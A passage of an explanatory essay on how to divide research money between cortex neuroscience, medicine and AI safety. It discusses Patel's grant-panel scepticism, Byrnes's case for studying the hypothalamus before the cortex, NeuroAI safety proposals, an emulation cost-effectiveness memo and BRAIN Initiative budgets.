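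Schizophrenia is a harder case for the sceptics, because researchers acted on a specific finding about the cortex. David Lewis and colleagues showed that certain inhibitory neurons in the prefrontal cortex of people with schizophrenia make less of an enzyme needed to produce GABA. These neurons help to coordinate activity during working memory, which the illness often impairs. A drug that strengthened their effect on other cells should therefore improve patients' thinking. In 2008 Lewis's group reported encouraging signs from a trial of such a drug in 15 men. Robert Buchanan and colleagues then tested it in 60 patients and in 2011 reported no benefit over placebo.

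The drug may have been too weak, or the patients may have been ill for too long. The neurons may also make less GABA because the cortex is compensating for some other fault, in which case restoring inhibition would not help. The tissue came from people who had died, so it couldn't show which change came first. In 2024 the US regulator approved the first schizophrenia drug in decades that works without blocking dopamine receptors. Its active ingredient, xanomeline, dates from the 1990s, when a drug company testing it for Alzheimer's disease noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations.

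## How should research money and effort be divided?

Funders have to choose projects before anyone knows what the work will produce, as xanomeline's history suggests. Researchers give them conflicting advice about cortex research, mostly because they disagree about how likely a finding is to improve AI and whether faster progress in AI would be good.

### A higher bar for claims about AI

Patel has sat on several grant panels and writes in his slides that he saw "jaw-dropping claims" there. He wants reviewers to be much more sceptical of claims that an expensive brain experiment will advance AI. He instead favours research to understand the brain and relieve disease, including deep brain stimulation for depression and a technique in which patients learn to change their own brain activity by watching it during a scan. His slides misdate the talk to March 25, 2023. The National Academies' agenda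 lists it for March 25, 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

This advice follows from his belief that AI mostly needs more data and processing power. According to the National Academies, when someone asked him whether new findings about the brain's dynamics were already informing AI, he said that the specific architectural patterns neuroscientists have found rarely appear in AI, probably because AI did not evolve under the same physical limits.

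As one of three exceptions, Patel would consider paying for "responseomes", very large datasets that show how an area of the brain responds to many different stimuli, because engineers could use them to pretrain AI for tasks such as vision. These would be among the most expensive experiments in the field, so whether he would fund them depends on their chance of success as well as their price. The networks that became harder to fool after learning to match human brain scans are some evidence for this exception.

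He would also support theoretical work on small, simple networks, since nobody can fully explain how even these learn. In an image-recognition example from his slides, widening a network's filters makes it rely less on fine detail, so an attacker has to change an image more to fool it. The mouse recordings' contribution to AI turned out to be mostly the same shift away from fine detail, which theorists can produce without recording from mice.

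The remaining exception is auditing, which means tracing an AI system's decisions back to their causes. Patel's tool estimates how much each training example influenced a decision. In one demonstration, removing a random fifth of the training data lowered a network's accuracy from 84% to 82%, while removing the fifth that the tool rated most important lowered it to 73%. Patel discloses that he co-founded and runs Audit AI, which develops the tool, so he would profit if funders accepted this exception. Neither auditing nor the theory of small networks requires new measurements of the cortex.

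Patel's rule would only stop researchers from using a speculative benefit to AI to justify an experiment that isn't otherwise worth its cost. A critic could object that grant panels can't recognise the experiments that will matter to AI in thirty years. Nobody in 1959 could have known that Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from a cat would help computers to read handwriting. But the rule would not have stopped those recordings, because Hubel and Wiesel wanted to understand vision. Their later work on kittens also helped persuade doctors to treat cataracts and squints earlier in childhood.

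### People and equipment for both fields

Zador and colleagues blame the lack of transfer between neuroscience and AI on a shortage of people who know both fields, so they want to fund training. Doctoral students would take courses and work in laboratories outside their own discipline. Researchers trained in AI would spend one to three years in neuroscience laboratories, first applying AI to the data and later bringing ideas back to AI. Zador and colleagues warn that a lone outsider in a department rarely thrives, so they recommend sending groups.

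Fellous and colleagues also want cheaper access to hardware. They would like a successor to MOSIS, a US programme that let university researchers make their own chips at an affordable price from the 1980s to the 2010s. Academics could take over old AI chips when companies replace them. Robot makers could agree on standard ways for sensors, motors and controllers to communicate, so that a laboratory could replace one part without redesigning the whole machine. For the largest projects, Fellous and colleagues suggest learning from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where thousands of scientists share equipment that no single group could afford.

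Many of these researchers would receive the money, which is a reason for some caution. DeepMind's record is also some evidence against their diagnosis. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, co-founded the company, which had plenty of computing power and employed many people who knew both fields. At Patel's workshop, Terrence Sejnowski named it as a place where neuroscientists and engineers can meet. If a shortage of such people were the main obstacle, DeepMind should have produced a series of important techniques from detailed findings about the cortex. It produced some interesting work, including the method for protecting important weights, but its leading models are now transformers, like those of other companies.

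DeepMind is only one company, and commercial pressure may have pushed it towards methods that already worked. Training people also has an advantage over most large experiments, because they remain useful if the original idea fails. Someone who knows neural networks and the cortex can, for example, work on speech implants.

### Social instincts before the cortex

Steven Byrnes also wants less effort spent on how the cortex computes, but his reason is that the research could succeed before anyone knows how to make AGI care about people. He would like researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, "ideally with a very long gap" in between.

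Byrnes says neuroscience is now doing nearly the opposite, with almost all the best researchers who have a talent for algorithms studying the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study the hypothalamus and brainstem mostly where these connect directly to the learning systems. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain decides that something is rewarding. He also expects the cortex to be easier to understand, so it will probably come first unless there is a deliberate effort to change the order.

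He considers whether understanding the cortex later might do harm. AGI would then be more likely to come from some other line of AI research, and politics, computer security and chips would all have changed. He doesn't think these effects clearly favour an earlier or a later date. He prefers a later date because it would give people more time to learn how to make AGI safe.

Byrnes nevertheless supports connectomics. He expects more maps of the cortex to help only slightly in working out its learning rule. The hypothalamus and brainstem, however, contain hundreds of small circuits with their own jobs, and researchers seldom measure one unless it matters to a well-studied disease. They have plenty of data on hunger circuits, for example, because of obesity. Cheap maps would cover the neglected circuits. The hypothalamus is also only about 4 cubic centimetres, a third of 1% of the brain. If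 mapping a whole human brain would cost $20 billion, mapping the hypothalamus might cost roughly $70 million.

His other reason is emulation. If complete maps of human brains already existed when researchers worked out the brain's algorithms, brain-like AGI would still become possible first, but emulation might follow soon after. With luck and very good secrecy, the people who had the algorithms could then spend a few years using them only for emulation.

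His order of study has several problems. Marblestone suspects that the brain's built-in rewards are what AI most lacks, so understanding them could also bring AGI sooner. The research may also not fit the AGI that engineers build, because circuits that steer a cortex-like learner may be of little use for steering a language model. Byrnes's plan depends partly on his expectation that language models will stop improving before they become AGI. Finally, public funders can't control the order. Flourish has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm, and if universities slowed down, a private company might find it first.

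Delaying this research would probably harm patients less than it seems. Speech implants and transplanted cells work without a theory of cortical computation, and Byrnes isn't asking anyone to stop developing them. People waiting for artificial sight would have more to lose from a delay.

### Using the brain to make AI safer

A larger group wants to study the brain, including the cortex, to make AI safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that people are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations and understand what others mean, and they can cooperate. If researchers learned how the brain makes this possible, engineers might be able to build the same abilities into AI.

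Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals and prefer those that would improve safety without making AI much more capable. Researchers could build detailed models of the visual system to find out why it is so hard to fool. They could try to infer the brain's own rewards, so that AI systems do what people mean and not just what they literally ask for. Methods for studying neurons could also help explain what happens inside an artificial network. For the next seven years, Mineault and colleagues recommend better devices for recording from neurons, large recordings of people and animals behaving naturally, and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simple model neurons.

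Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people also fight wars, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. They would copy only particular good properties, such as robust vision, rather than a whole mind. That seems feasible for vision, where researchers can test the result against a clear standard. It is much less clear that anyone could separate loyalty to friends from hostility to outsiders, because the two may depend on the same circuits.

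The programme also relies on data that is slow to collect. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Mineault and colleagues use an estimate that computing power for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over five years, electrode recordings would therefore grow about 2-fold, imaging about 9-fold, and AI computing between 64-fold and 1,000-fold. They think enough money could reduce the doubling time for electrodes to two years, but recordings would still grow much more slowly than AI computing. If AGI arrives by 2028, most of these projects will finish too late.

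Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. A robot that copes better with unfamiliar rooms is both safer and more capable, and its maker would want it for both reasons. A simulation of the mouse cortex could aid the search for the cortex's learning rule, which Byrnes wants to postpone.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is probably the safest choice on the list, but Mineault and colleagues suspect that engineers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas from neuroscience. They think the opposite direction is less explored, and that researchers could apply the methods that work best on artificial networks to the brain. That would help neuroscience, but it is a weaker reason to fund neuroscience from an AI safety budget.

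### What $100 million for emulation would buy

Some people hope that emulations of trustworthy people could help humanity through the arrival of AGI. djbinder's 2026 memo tests whether $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would help with this. Its answer is that the money would bring the first human emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days:

| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation before then | Share of the total from an extra $100 million | Months saved by all the research | Months saved by the $100 million |
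|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column changes little because a later AGI leaves more time for useful research but also more time for others to fund it. The months saved are few because djbinder expects AGI to do most of the work on emulation, faster than people could. Byrnes thinks an early connectome could make emulation possible almost as soon as brain-like AGI, but djbinder thinks it might lack the right molecular information, which nobody can identify until they know the rules by which neurons change.

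Nine days would matter only in unusual circumstances. AI systems will probably be far cheaper than emulations, so djbinder counts a benefit only if countries agree to stop developing AI for a while and emulated people can do something valuable in that time. An emulation takes about 12 months to build after AGI. If the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that an extra Δ months makes the difference is roughly:

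h × Δ × e^(−h × 12)

This is highest when h is 1/12. With a Δ of 0.3 months it comes to 0.9%, and djbinder uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The whole chain is then:

- a 0.3% chance that the earlier date makes the difference
- a 10% chance that emulations are useful for safety at all
- a 10% chance that countries agree to a pause, if emulations are useful
- a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe, if the emulations arrive in time

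0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would lower the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. djbinder concludes that this is probably not cost-effective, though $10 million might be. The field is too small to absorb large sums quickly, so $10 million would save 0.15 months, $100 million only twice that, and $1 billion only half a month.

The multiplication is correct, but every number in it is a guess. If the two 10% chances were both 30%, the benefit would be nine times larger, and $100 million would do more good per dollar than the $10 million that djbinder thinks might be worth spending. The calculation also leaves out medicine and basic neuroscience, as well as any harm from bringing AGI forward by a day or so. It is a good argument against funding emulation to make AGI safe, but it has little bearing on the small-animal projects that emulation researchers want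 to start with, which could be worth their cost as neuroscience.

### What funders are paying for now

The largest public programme for this kind of research in the United States is the BRAIN Initiative, run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It gets a regular budget and, until now, extra money from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law. The first three rows come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and the last from The Transmitter:

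| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

Congress passed the 2026 budget in early February, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The BRAIN Initiative's Cures Act money ends with that budget year. Unless Congress replaces it, the programme will have about a third of what it had in 2023. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked Congress to give the programme $468 million for 2027. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by November, and its temporary funding law expires on December 11, according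 to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Brain mapping remains one of the programme's priorities, along with an atlas of cell types, tools for reaching particular cells, and research on behaviour. Its mapping project, BRAIN CONNECTS, began in 2023 with 11 grants worth about $150 million over five years. One of the largest grants funds a map of 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the volume of the MICrONS map. The tissue comes from the hippocampus and the area around it, so even this project is not mainly about the neocortex.

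The BRAIN Initiative's supporters mostly defend it on medical grounds, as Patel would want. Montojo, who heads the Dana Foundation, a private funder of brain research, defends federal spending by pointing to patients and possible treatments. Private investors are now funding brain research in the hope that it will help build AI, and Flourish alone has raised more than the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget. That weakens the case for spending public money for the same purpose, although a company can keep its discoveries secret and a public programme usually publishes them.

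Donors are also paying for the new Stanford Digital Brain Project, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2, 2026). Over five years, Stanford plans to scan roughly 100 people for a total of about 14,000 hours and train an AI model on the results. The donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose how much they are giving.

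The Transmitter notes open questions about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. The type of data is one reason for doubt. The project's MRI scanner can't show single cells, and it measures blood flow, which responds seconds after the neurons do. Its other method, magnetoencephalography, detects neurons' magnetic fields within milliseconds but locates them only roughly. A model trained on both kinds of data might predict which areas respond to a film or a sentence, and doctors might learn from how a patient's brain differs. The model would not be an emulation, and it probably wouldn't reveal how the cortex learns. It is closest to Patel's responseomes, which he thinks could help AI.

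### One grant under different assumptions

An example with invented numbers shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose a funder must spend $100 million on either a map of part of the human cortex or a set of clinical trials. The map would produce $80 million of medical benefit and the trials $120 million. The trials would have no effect on AI, but the map has some chance of leading to a discovery that brings AGI forward by a year. Assume for now that getting AGI a year earlier would do $10 billion of either good or harm.

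value of the map = $80 million ± chance of transfer × $10 billion

| Chance of transfer | Map, if faster AGI is good | Map, if faster AGI is bad | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.1% | $90 million | $70 million | $120 million |
| Middle, 1% | $180 million | −$20 million | $120 million |
| High, 5% | $580 million | −$420 million | $120 million |

If faster AGI is good, the map is the better choice once the chance of transfer passes 0.4%. djbinder's central estimate is that $100 million of emulation research brings AGI forward by 0.8 days. That is equivalent to a chance of about 0.2%, which favors the trials, but the memo's high case is equivalent to 1%, which favors the map. If faster AGI is bad, the trials are the better choice in every row, and the map does more harm than good above 0.8%. In that case, evidence that cortical findings transfer to AI is a reason not to pay for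 them.

The $10 billion value is probably far too low. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so if AGI raised output by just 1%, having it a year earlier would be worth over $1 trillion. With $1 trillion in the formula, even the low chance of transfer adds or subtracts $1 billion. That is enough to put the map ahead in every row if faster AGI is good, or behind in every row if it is bad. Unless the chance of transfer is extremely small, the ranking depends mainly on whether people want AGI sooner, and experiments on the cortex can't settle that.

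This is a good practical argument for Patel's rule. When the stakes are this high, a researcher can make almost any experiment look worthwhile, and a critic can make it look dangerous, by claiming it has a tiny chance of leading to a breakthrough in AI. A panel that ignores such claims until someone offers evidence can at least compare the medical benefits, which it knows something about.

Byrnes thinks faster AGI would be bad, but he would give some cortex projects a lower chance of transfer than others. He would put a wiring map in the low row. At the original $10 billion, a funder who agreed with him would choose the map if its medical benefit rose from $80 million to more than $130 million. A project to find the cortex's learning rule would belong in the high row, and that funder would choose it only if its medical benefit exceeded $620 million.
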